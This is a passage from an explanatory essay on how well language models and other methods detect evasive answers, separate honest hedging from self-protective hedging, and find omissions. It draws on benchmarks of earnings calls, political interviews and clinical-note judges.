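### How much easier than lying?

The counts published by Tzouvaras and colleagues allow a rough comparison with lie detection. If every answer other than a clear reply counts as unclear, their system flagged 139 of the 152 unclear answers in the hidden test and wrongly flagged 16 of the 85 clear ones. That gives a d-prime of about 2.25, compared with 0.20 for people judging lies from a single statement.

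The comparison favours the models in one respect, because the correct label in CLARITY is human readers' judgement of the answer, whereas a good dataset of lies labels a lie correctly even if nobody would notice it. If a dodge fooled the annotators, it was labelled a clear reply, and a model that caught it would have been marked wrong. Studies by Clementson, cited by Kawada, found that viewers often miss dodges unless something alerts them. Annotators presumably miss fewer, since they have the question in front of them and a list of evasions to look for. Still, the benchmark can show only that models agree with careful readers, so it leaves open whether they would detect a dodge that those readers missed.

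Kawada suggests that models may be too generous to evasive speakers because their training rewards agreeable interpretations, but its development results show no general tendency to accept ambivalent answers as clear. The system accepted 42 of 206 ambivalent answers as clear (20 per cent) and marked down 22 of 79 clear answers as ambivalent (28 per cent). The first kind of mistake made up 55 per cent of all errors and the second 29 per cent, because the development set contained far more ambivalent answers.

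### Refusals and half-answers

Explicit refusals usually contain recognisable words, such as "no comment" or "I can't speak to that". A partial answer does address some of the question, so the reader has to notice which part it leaves out. The results by type broadly reflect this difference.

The development and hidden sets together contained 37 refusals and 37 partial answers. Grok recognised 27 of the refusals and 12 of the partial answers, and Gemini recognised 29 and 15. Both models recognised all 13 requests for clarification and about nine in ten claims of ignorance. Grok recognised 45 per cent of the cases of dodging, and Gemini 55 per cent.

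The figures for partial answers are unstable. The models found 71 and 64 per cent of them in the development set, but only 9 and 26 per cent in the hidden set. One set had 14 examples and the other had 23, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The three models in Kawada's development tests also varied in how well they recognised clear non-replies, with F1 scores from 0.35 to 0.75. This spread is much wider than for ambivalent answers, but it is based on only 23 examples.

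### Executives and analysts

Detectors can identify some non-answers by their wording, as research on company earnings calls shows. In these calls, executives present their results and then take questions, mostly from financial analysts. For *Non-answers during conference calls*, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) wrote text patterns to match phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers" and "I don't know". They applied the patterns to two million exchanges from 2002 to 2015 and found non-answers to about 11 per cent of questions.

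Checked against human labels on 500 responses, the method caught 79 per cent of the non-answers, and 59 per cent of its flags were correct. Its overall accuracy was 89 per cent. Together, these figures imply that only about 71 of the 500 responses were non-answers, so a program that never flagged anything would have been almost as accurate, at 86 per cent.

The patterns missed some evasive answers only because of their wording. They matched "not at liberty to disclose" but not "not at liberty to share". No list of phrases could have caught some of the other answers. When asked why Adobe's traditional software cost more in Australia, its chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, kept talking about the importance of another product, Creative Cloud. Nothing he said sounds like a refusal, so a reader has to compare the subject of the answer with the subject of the question to recognise the evasion.

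*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise answers that avoid the question. The researchers started with 22.7 million exchanges from earnings calls and built a training set of 84,000 and a test set of 1,000. They sorted answers into three levels. A direct answer fully addresses the core of the question. An intermediate answer gives related context but sidesteps the specific request, as when an analyst asked about joint ventures and acquisitions and the manager praised the company's balance sheet. A fully evasive answer refuses, ignores the question or goes off topic. The researchers had tried five levels in a pilot, but annotators disagreed too often.

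The leading models had macro-F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.85. The table also shows the F1 score for each level and each model's role in creating the training labels.

| Model | Part in the labelling | Direct | Intermediate | Fully evasive | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | Trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Labeller and judge | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
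| Claude Opus 4.5 | Labeller and judge | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7 | None | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Every model did best on fully evasive answers, and all but GPT-5.2 did worst on intermediate ones. Eva-4B, a small model that Ma and colleagues trained for this task, rarely confused direct and fully evasive answers, and 95 per cent of its errors were between neighbouring levels. About half of its errors were direct answers that it classified as intermediate, typically because the executive had hedged. It also tended to misclassify answers as direct when an analyst asked "how much" and the executive listed specific actions without giving a number.

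### Who wrote the answer key?

The labelling process makes these scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each labelled the exchanges. In the 3,645 cases where they disagreed, those two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. Two of the three judges were therefore assessing their own labels, and if both had voted for their own, GPT-5.2 would have decided every disputed case.

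A model tested on labels it helped to write has an advantage. Ma and colleagues limited this problem by having a human expert label the 1,000 test answers. But they also call this set "human-validated", which may mean the expert checked labels that a model had already assigned, and an expert is more likely to accept a model's label than to arrive at it independently. The advantage is probably modest, because GLM-4.7 took no part in the labelling and still scored 0.83, ahead of GPT-5.2.

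Few of the human labels have been checked. A second person labelled 100 of the 1,000 answers and agreed with the first on 89, and ten of the eleven disagreements involved the intermediate level. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere from about 83 to 95 per cent. The best models agreed with the first person on roughly 85 per cent of answers, so they may already match a second human reader or may fall ten points short.

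The three judges also had different thresholds for calling an answer evasive. On the disputed answers, Opus chose "direct" 53 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57 per cent of the time, while Gemini chose "fully evasive" 24 per cent of the time, more often than either of the others. Any model trained on a judge's labels picks up that judge's leanings. When Ma and colleagues trained Eva-4B on Opus's verdicts instead of the majority's, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.81. A company measuring how evasive its suppliers are could get different results from different models, even if all the models ranked the suppliers in the same order.

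The mix of answers also makes a model's flags more reliable on the benchmark than they would be on real calls, because a third of the test set is fully evasive. Suppose a model scores 0.915 on those answers, with equal precision and recall, which means it wrongly flags about 4 per cent of the rest. At the same rates, in 1,000 questions from real calls, of which 110 go unanswered, it would catch about 101 and wrongly flag about 38. Roughly 73 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with 91.5 per cent on the benchmark.

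### Measuring relevance without labels

Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, avoid the trouble with labels by measuring how easily a language model can pick out the real answer to a question from a random set of answers to other questions. An answer that is easy to pick out must have engaged with what the questioner said. The model learns from the questions and answers, much as a search engine learns to match queries with documents, so nobody has to decide what counts as evasive.

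One study examined answers given during Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons, where members question the government. Some answers had only a weak connection to their questions, which suggests evasion. Most were at least moderately relevant, and far more relevant than random replies would be. The quality of answers also varied with the party of the member who asked.

This score measures relevance, which is only part of answering a question. Bronston's reply about the Zurich account would be easy to pick out from unrelated testimony because it concerns a Swiss bank account. His "No, sir" to the previous question was complete and truthful, but it would fit thousands of other questions equally well. The method is therefore better for comparing parties or periods across many long answers than for deciding whether one witness avoided one question.

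### Reasons for not answering

None of these methods identifies a speaker's motive. The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her co-authors argued in 1990 that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them. A minister asked to choose between two popular hospitals may avoid the question without hiding any fact. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating a system's output as evidence of a politician's honesty or intent, and describe their labels as structured human judgements about the reply.

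Executives have commercial and legal reasons to withhold information. Gow and colleagues found more non-answers to questions about products, especially where competition was stronger, which is consistent with managers keeping information from rivals. Companies about to raise money were more forthcoming overall, but less willing to discuss future performance shortly before selling shares or bonds, when the risk of a lawsuit is higher.

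*Does Silence Speak?* (2010), an earlier study of conference calls, found that investors nonetheless tend to take silence as bad news. Sometimes they have reason to. In a later version of their paper, Gow and colleagues (2023) report that managers tend to leave questions about performance unanswered, though less so when the news is good. Across thousands of calls, this pattern suggests that some managers withhold disappointing results, but it cannot show whether a particular manager who says "we don't disclose those numbers" is hiding a poor quarter or following a policy she would also apply to a good one.

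## Telling honest uncertainty from self-protective hedging

A hedged reply can still answer the question, and linguists regard hedging as an ordinary part of speaking well. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many statements are true only to a degree and that hedges make them "fuzzier" or less fuzzy. It also cites Fraser, who considers hedging a basic skill that lets speakers show how committed they are to a claim. Witnesses can use that skill to express real uncertainty or to leave themselves room to retreat if evidence contradicts them.

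### The same words, two uses

Suppose one of the failed valves later causes an accident, and the plant manager testifies at an inquiry. She might limit what she says in four ways.

| What she limits | Her testimony | Honest use | Self-protective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "To my knowledge, nobody complained." | Complaints normally reach her, and none did. | She told staff to send complaints to somebody else. |
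| Memory | "I don't recall seeing the March log." | She signs dozens of logs a month, and this was two years ago. | She remembers it, and doubts that anyone can prove it. |
| Degree | "There were no significant problems." | Both failed valves were spares that were not in use. | She privately counts two failed safety valves as insignificant. |
| Source | "I was told the valves were fine." | She relied on the technician who tested them. | She read the log herself and is shifting the blame. |

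A reader cannot tell from the transcript alone whether a hedge reflects honest uncertainty or self-protection. It can be both, since a witness may be unsure and still welcome the protection.

Some hedges are easier for an investigator to test than others. If a witness says "I was told," the inquiry can call the person who told them. If the witness says there were "no significant problems," the investigator can ask what the insignificant ones were. "I don't recall" is the hardest of the three to disprove because it is a claim only about the witness's memory.

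Software can find hedging words fairly reliably, at least within the field it was built for. But according to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), existing computational work does not distinguish performed hesitancy from real uncertainty.

### When a careful answer looks evasive

The most common error by EvasionBench's classifier, Eva-4B, was labelling a direct answer as intermediate, usually because the executive had hedged. This accounted for about 79 of its 152 errors, or 52 per cent. A third of the 1,000 test answers were direct, so Eva-4B mislabelled roughly one direct answer in four this way.

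In an example from Ma and colleagues, an analyst asked, "Is that still expected to occur?" and the executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The executive answered yes, and "expect" only repeats the analyst's word. The analyst didn't ask for a date; if he had, "soon" would have been vague.

The benchmark's definitions probably contributed to the problem. They list "I think", "it's possible" and conditional phrasing as indicators of an intermediate answer, so a model trained on the resulting labels could learn to treat hedging itself as evasion. Only about a tenth of Eva-4B's errors were unique to it, while five or six of the leading models shared a third of them. Ma and colleagues take the shared errors as a sign that those answers are ambiguous. The models would also share errors if they all tended to read too much into hedges, and the published counts don't separate the two explanations.

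Removing the hedge and checking whether the rest answers the question would catch some of these false alarms. "It will occur soon" still answers the analyst's question. But the executive asked about joint ventures and acquisitions said, "I think we're in a very strong position," which doesn't answer the question even without "I think". Ma and colleagues did not test this check. It would only separate hedging from evasion, and would not show whether the executive really expected the event to happen.

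### When the hedge disappears

The opposite mistake, which people also make, is to record a tentative statement as a firm one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of medical consultations. One transcript included the remark "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note gave a definite diagnosis. In the larger set of notes, such "hardened uncertainty" was the third most common discrepancy, after missing facts and outright errors.

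The fullest measurement of this fault in language models is in *From 'May' to 'Is'* by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), who gave models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models paraphrased the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones for a newspaper or simplified the radiology ones for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether either version of each sentence expressed the main finding with greater certainty, without being told which was the original.

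In the main experiment, which used five smaller or older models, certainty changed in 38 to 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases and in up to 75 per cent of the newspaper versions. The radiology figures were lower, between 13 and 38 per cent. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. The least certain scientific findings were affected most, and four of the five models made at least half of them sound more certain.

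Larger models did better on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

| Model | Science as news: certainty changed | Science as news: certainty raised | Radiology paraphrase: certainty changed | Radiology paraphrase: certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% | 16% |

GPT-5.4 weakened the scientific findings more often than it strengthened them. The same judge found a change in 24 per cent of journalists' news reports on these findings, although the journalists were not following the same instructions.

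These percentages count slight shifts as well as large ones, and judgments of certainty are partly subjective. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed with one another only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average better than a typical participant did, so it is a reasonable substitute for human judges, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the shifts.

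The team also tested whole documents, in tasks that included summarising academic abstracts. In those summaries, 15 to 25 per cent of the claims they could match to the original had changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In whole radiology reports, only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences changed. The researchers had validated their measure against human judgement for single sentences, but not for whole documents.

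In radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. When the prompt told models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty, the rate of certainty changes in newspaper versions fell from 64 to 42 per cent. Increases and decreases also became roughly equal, which removes the overall slant, but an individual witness's caveat can still be lost.

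Spoken testimony may be especially likely to lose its hedges when shortened. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Compression tended to reduce conversational hedges more than it increased formal ones.

Neither experiment used legal or regulatory testimony, but the risk there is clear. An inquiry might have one model summarise each witness and a second look for contradictions. If the manager's "to my knowledge, all twelve passed" reaches the second model as "all twelve passed", the log appears to show that she stated a falsehood, though she never made the unqualified claim. If she added "to my knowledge" to protect herself, the summary has deleted the words that would have prompted somebody to ask what she had looked at.

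### How models read uncertainty words

A reader has to decide how much doubt a hedge expresses. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked them to give a number for how probable Sonia thought rain was, regardless of their own opinion. Seven of the ten models tested matched the group's answers better than the average individual did.

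The models did worse when they had prior knowledge of whether the statement was true. The six best rated the same uncertainty word about seven points higher, on average, when it described a true statement than when it described a false one. People showed a much smaller difference. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it wrote headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called their conclusions "probable". For human-caused climate change, it wrote that scientists "conclude"; for vaccines and autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline understates how sure those scientists were, though most readers would welcome its caution. A model reading testimony could likewise confuse the witness's certainty with its own estimate of how plausible her story is.

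Models do not seem to lose caveats because they already believe the claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between models' prior belief in scientific claims and whether they strengthened them.

Newer models still rank probability words in roughly the same order as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. The models generally assigned higher probabilities than people do, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 per cent on average and people at about 37. But the words appeared without a speaker or statement, so the experiment can't show whether newer models still confuse a speaker's confidence with their own.

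A human average is also a doubtful standard for "possible". According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand the word to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent. They also take uncertainty words to mean a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences would be severe. A manager who says "it's possible a valve failed" has therefore claimed very little, and no test log could prove her wrong.

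*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) separately tested how models respond to source hedges. Models read a short description of a scene and estimated how likely a further statement about it was. They then received a new fact that made the statement more or less likely, introduced either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the hearsay version moved the estimate 2 to 9 percentage points less in the right direction than the "you learned" version.

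For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average shift fell from 25 points to 20. So models do discount what follows this kind of hedge. But GPT-6.1 Sol also moved its estimate the wrong way for 9 per cent of the plainly stated facts and 12 per cent of the reported ones. Nobody knows how large the discount should have been, because the dataset records only the direction in which each fact should move the estimate. "Someone" is also anonymous and has no stake in the matter, unlike a manager who says "I was told" to keep her job.

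### Hedging and credibility

Lawyers have long worried that hedging makes witnesses less believable. In the summer of 1974, researchers taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court in Durham, North Carolina, recording more than 150 hours. *Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) used the tapes to describe how witnesses speak. One style, which became known as "powerless" speech, combines hedges with hesitations, very polite phrasing and other signs of deference. In a 1978 experiment, Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr presented the same evidence in powerful and powerless styles, and participants found the powerless witness less credible.

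That experiment changed several features of speech at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from hedges. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) used a simulated trial that varied only hedges and hesitations. Speakers who used few of either seemed the most authoritative, and the two features also affected participants' judgments of guilt.

Language models can show a similar bias against hedged answers even when they are given the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark in which a model marks an answer against a reference. In one set, GPT-4o accepted 93 per cent of correct answers in plain wording but only 74 per cent when they contained phrases such as "I'm not sure". The much smaller Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95 to 48 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, accepting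 slightly more of the hedged answers. On a sample of 100 questions, human markers were 87 per cent accurate with or without hedges.

EMBER's human markers could check each answer against a reference. Participants in the courtroom experiments had nothing to check the witness against, so they judged her by how she sounded. The human advantage over models may lie in using a reference properly when there is one, so these results don't show that people are fairer to hedgers in general.

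The closest equivalent of the courtroom experiments for language models used job interviews. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two answers to each of 100 interview questions, with the same content but with or without hedges. Seven models scored the answers on a five-point scale, and all seven scored the confident versions higher. The confident versions averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, and the models more often recommended rejecting the hedging candidate. The researchers also cite evidence that women hedge somewhat more than men in interviews, so the penalty would affect women more.

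Neither experiment tested the models released in 2026, so the penalty may have shrunk. Where it remains, a manager who lies outright gains credibility over a colleague who truthfully says that she believes the valves passed but did not check them.

### What could separate the two uses

One clue is whether the speaker was in a position to know. "To my knowledge" is natural from someone who never handled the tests, but odd from the person who signed the test log. Job descriptions, meeting records and signatures can show what the speaker had access to, though not whether they paid attention.

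In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, the effect of hedges on how authoritative people found a speaker depended on the speaker's expertise. The closest test of language models varied the reliability of an outside source and asked the models to choose words rather than judge testimony. It used Turkish, which has one past-tense ending associated with events the speaker witnessed and another associated with inference or hearsay. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, had 75 native speakers complete sentences that attributed news either to a trustworthy source, such as a text alert from the council, or to a doubtful one, such as a neighbour. Among answers that used one of the two endings, the "witnessed" form made up 68 per cent for trustworthy sources and 52 per cent for doubtful ones. Of ten mostly small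 models, two clearly shifted the same way in the basic version of the task, one shifted the opposite way, and the rest showed no reliable effect or gave too few usable answers. These results don't show whether a model would find "to my knowledge" suspicious when it comes from the person who signed the log.

Another clue is which topics the manager hedges on, though the comparison is fairer when it uses facts she had the same chance to learn. Suppose she hedges nine of her ten answers about the failed valves but only two of her twenty answers about everything else. She may have run everything else herself and heard about the valves second-hand. But if she remembers the ten passes on a page of the log and cannot recall the two failures listed beside them, lack of access does not explain the difference.

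A model could look for this pattern in a long transcript, but the tests described so far don't measure whether it would. EvasionBench and CLARITY, the contest based on presidential interviews, both score each answer separately. A suitable test would need complete testimony, with labels showing which questions threatened the witness and what she could have known.

Follow-up questions can supply what a transcript lacks. If an inquiry asks a manager who told her that the valves were fine, an honest manager can often name the technician and say roughly when they spoke, which the inquiry can check. A manager who invented the conversation must give a detail that the technician may deny, or hedge again. Follow-up questions are less effective at testing a claim not to remember. An honest witness may still recall nothing, and if the inquiry shows her the log with her initials on it, she might say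 "now I remember" whether or not she had been honest.

In all the experiments on hedging, models labelled, scored or rewrote existing statements and could not question the speaker. A model with only a transcript can still check whether anyone pressed the witness on her hedge and whether her next answer added anything an investigator could verify.

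## Finding omissions when a full record is available

An omission should be easiest to find when the reader has both the document and the record it is supposed to reflect. The inspector could check the manager's report against the March test log for anything the report leaves out, without having to interpret her wording or guess at her motives. Language models can make the same comparison, but they have been far better at noticing what somebody added to a document than what they took out.

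### Spotting deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of the task. It gave a model an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test items used poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software). The original and the copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), well within the input limit of every model tested.

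Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1 score, 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 70. GPT-4o scored 42. No model scored above 40 on pull requests. A short program that compares two files line by line could have solved every task.

The researchers then inserted lines instead of deleting them. Three of the models found the added lines almost perfectly in poems and scored at least 86 on pull requests. Their scores for omissions were 57 per cent lower on average. The comparison was not quite fair, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a page of code even without the original beside it.

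Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy deletion removes several lines in a row, which a model can list together once it has found the gap. If so, models would have the most trouble with the omission a careful author would choose, a single damaging line cut from a long document.

### Why a gap might be hard to see

The proposed cause is the way attention works, the mechanism these models use to relate parts of a text to each other. Each token has a "key" that other tokens can match against to draw information from it. A deleted line leaves no tokens, so there is no key to match.

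To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 67 to 83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36 to 52 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40 to 62 for Llama 4 Maverick. The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the markers also show where to look, which would help any reader. The markers are no use in practice, since anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

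Later results suggest that the difficulty is not built into the design. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) reran the test on Claude Sonnet 4 while studying how to reproduce published benchmarks. The model scored 99 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only after the researchers split the work into smaller batches, checked each batch automatically and repeated those that failed. In the first full run, its pooled score was 71 with the original prompts and 59 with more generic ones.

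Pull requests remained difficult, but the problem was now false alarms rather than missed omissions. With the original prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 found 99.9 per cent of the deleted lines but scored only 45, because it listed about 13 lines per task when fewer than four were missing. With the generic prompts, it listed 26 lines per task and scored 23.

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on contracts, pull requests and mathematics problems. The models were still far from perfect at finding deletions, but they found insertions in pull requests almost perfectly, even though the inserted lines imitated the surrounding code. The earlier gap between finding deletions and finding insertions therefore did not depend on using Harry Potter as the test text.

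In the same experiment, Tong and colleagues added stray spaces inside words, as scanning software often does. Moderate damage lowered the models' scores most, and the scores partly recovered when a space separated every letter. A scanned test log with a few broken words on each line may therefore be a worse basis for comparison than one that looks much more garbled. Both experiments date from May 2026 and don't cover the stronger models released since.

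### From deleted lines to missing facts

A maintenance report summarises and rearranges its test log, so a program that compared the two line by line would flag nearly everything as missing. The reader has to check whether the report includes each fact in any wording.

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues studied whether language models that check clinical notes can tell when something is missing. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits of these tools, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors. Developers often check the drafts with another model, known as an "LLM judge", which compares each note with its transcript and reports any faults.

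The researchers needed notes with a known gap, and they could not assume that a doctor's own note was complete. Their audit of 98 notes from two public collections found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In some cases, tentative remarks had been recorded as diagnoses. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, although those in the first are brief by design.

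They therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts that each consultation established, and further model calls checked the list. A model then corrected the doctor's note to match the list. The team also included consultations it had written. They then made a flawed copy of each corrected note by deleting one fact, or by adding or altering one statement.

Deleting a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. A panel of models checked 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact and passed only 71. In most of the failures, the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

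The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. The main results use 495 of these pairs and 112 complete notes. Each omission is graded critical if it could change the patient's care or create a safety risk, supporting if it only weakens the record, or peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. Two models barely agreed on these grades without written criteria (a kappa of 0.18), but two graders who had criteria reached 0.66.

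Eight judge designs came from combining three choices:

- The prompt asked whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or asked that and whether anything important was missing.
- The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

All eight used the same GPT-family model without extended reasoning. Their "paired discrimination", for which guessing would give 0.5, ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

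### Why comparing pairs flatters a judge

Paired discrimination measures how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its complete twin, with ties counting half:

paired discrimination = share of pairs ranked correctly + ½ × share of pairs tied

The best of the eight judges ranked 43 per cent of the omission pairs correctly and scored both notes the same in another 41 per cent, for a result of about 0.63.

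Paired discrimination overstates how well a judge can spot flawed reports in practice, because comparing a report with its twin cancels out everything else that affects the score. Suppose a judge gives one complete report a 9 and its flawed twin an 8, and gives another complete report a 7 and its flawed twin a 6. It has ranked both pairs correctly, so its paired discrimination is a perfect 1. But an inspector receives only one version of each report, and any cut-off that catches both flawed reports would also flag the complete one that scored 7.

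On single notes, the best of the eight judges flagged 8.3 per cent of those with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges that also checked for completeness flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones.

New instructions mostly changed how readily the judges flagged problems, as they did in the experiments on lying. Deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" from one commercial prompt did not help, but adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13 to 26 per cent while false alarms stayed at 12 per cent. An automatic search for better prompts produced no gain that held up on new consultations. Letting one judge reason at length raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67.

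The choice of model also matters. Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model, and both again did much better on additions and alterations (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But one of them, which scored notes for completeness as well as accuracy, detected omissions in 19 to 21 per cent of the notes that had them, at a false-alarm rate of 1 to 4 per cent. None of the eight designs came close to this with the GPT model. The researchers could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

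### Listing the facts first

The method that helped most replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with many small questions about what is present. The researchers built it as a pipeline of separate model calls:

1. A model reads the record alone, without seeing the document, and lists the important facts. The clinical transcripts gave about 39 each.
2. A model drops any fact that the record does not support or that repeats another, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
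3. A model looks for each fact in the document and marks it as present, partly present or absent. It then takes a second look at the ones it marked absent.
4. A fixed rule flags the document if any critical fact is absent.

Suppose the manager's report says, "All twelve valves completed their March tests", and the log shows that valves 4 and 9 failed. The pipeline might produce this list:

| Fact from the log | Grade | In the report? |
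|---|---|---|
| Technicians tested twelve valves in March | Supporting | Present |
| Ten valves passed | Supporting | Absent |
| Valve 4 failed | Critical | Absent |
| Valve 9 failed | Critical | Absent |
| The tests began at 8 a.m. | Peripheral | Absent |

The two failures trigger a flag. A judge that checked only whether the log supported each statement would have passed the report, because the report's one sentence is true.

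The rule in the fourth step catches far more flawed notes than a coverage score, which averages the verdicts. One missing fact among about 38 barely lowers that score, so complete notes averaged 95.3 per cent and flawed ones 92.9. On the 47 consultations that the researchers set aside for testing, the rule caught 20.6 per cent of flawed notes, while a cut-off on the coverage score caught 7.6 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

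Giving a separate verdict on each fact helps more than listing the facts. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler pipeline that listed the facts and gave a verdict on each reached 0.79.

The other version of the method uses a single prompt, written by the program that automatically searched for prompts by rewriting them. With this prompt, the model lists the transcript's facts and then looks for each one in the note. The prompt worked poorly until the researchers let the model reason at length. They then flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

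The table compares both versions with two of the ordinary judges. It also includes d-prime, which measures skill separately from suspicion and is calculated from the published rates for single notes.

| Method | Paired, additions and alterations | Paired, omissions | Flawed notes found | False alarms | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Best yes-or-no judge | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
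| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Single prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The two versions have about the same d-prime, which suggests that the single prompt finds more omissions mainly because it flags them more readily. The versions raised false alarms on only 3 and 7 of the 112 complete notes, so the true false-alarm rates could be several points higher. Both versions did better on critical omissions. The pipeline found 40 per cent of these and the single prompt found 59 per cent.

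The pipeline cost $0.45 per note and the single prompt about $0.05. The pipeline names the missing fact and quotes the transcript passage that establishes it, whereas the single prompt returns only a score. If 50 of 1,000 reports had an omission, the pipeline would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag 26 complete reports, while the single prompt would catch 18 and wrongly flag 59. A person can dismiss one of the pipeline's false alarms by looking up a single fact, but would have to reread the whole report to dismiss one from the single prompt.

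The pipeline is poor at detecting additions, because an invented statement doesn't remove facts from the list, so a regulator would also need to run an ordinary accuracy check. The pipeline's advantage also shrinks with a better judge. On the Gemini model, the pipeline's rule caught 22.1 per cent of flawed notes and the ordinary completeness judge caught 16.5 per cent, both with a false alarm rate of 2.1 per cent.

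*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) takes another approach, using counterfactual versions of a source text to detect what a summary has left out. With four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, it scored 0.75 to 0.82 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flawed case above a sound one. The eight clinical judges scored 0.50 to 0.58 on the same measure, but on different material. The *COVERAGE-TRACE* test was small, with 68 pairs left after an audit found construction faults in 12 of the original 80.

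### Facts that survive under another heading

Neither the pipeline nor the single prompt can detect when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the document. In the 57 such pairs in the main set, the pipeline flagged none of the flawed notes and the single prompt flagged 4, about the same rate at which it flags complete notes.

In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the whole benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a doctor who read only the section where the fact belonged would miss it. This weakens the argument that the methods are right not to flag these omissions because the note still contains the fact.

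Authors can bury facts in the same way. The plant manager could leave the failures out of her section on safety tests and mention in a purchasing appendix that she had ordered replacements for "valves 4 and 9, which failed in March". The pipeline would find both failures in the report and flag neither, and she could truthfully say she had disclosed them. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, so that a misplaced fact would count as missing from the section where it belongs, but they have not tested this.

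The method is also weak at detecting spin, because the pipeline checks whether a fact is present without measuring how prominent or favourable the wording is. If the manager reports "an 83 per cent pass rate", a checker may reasonably decide that the report at least partly discloses the failures.

### Accidental gaps and deliberate ones

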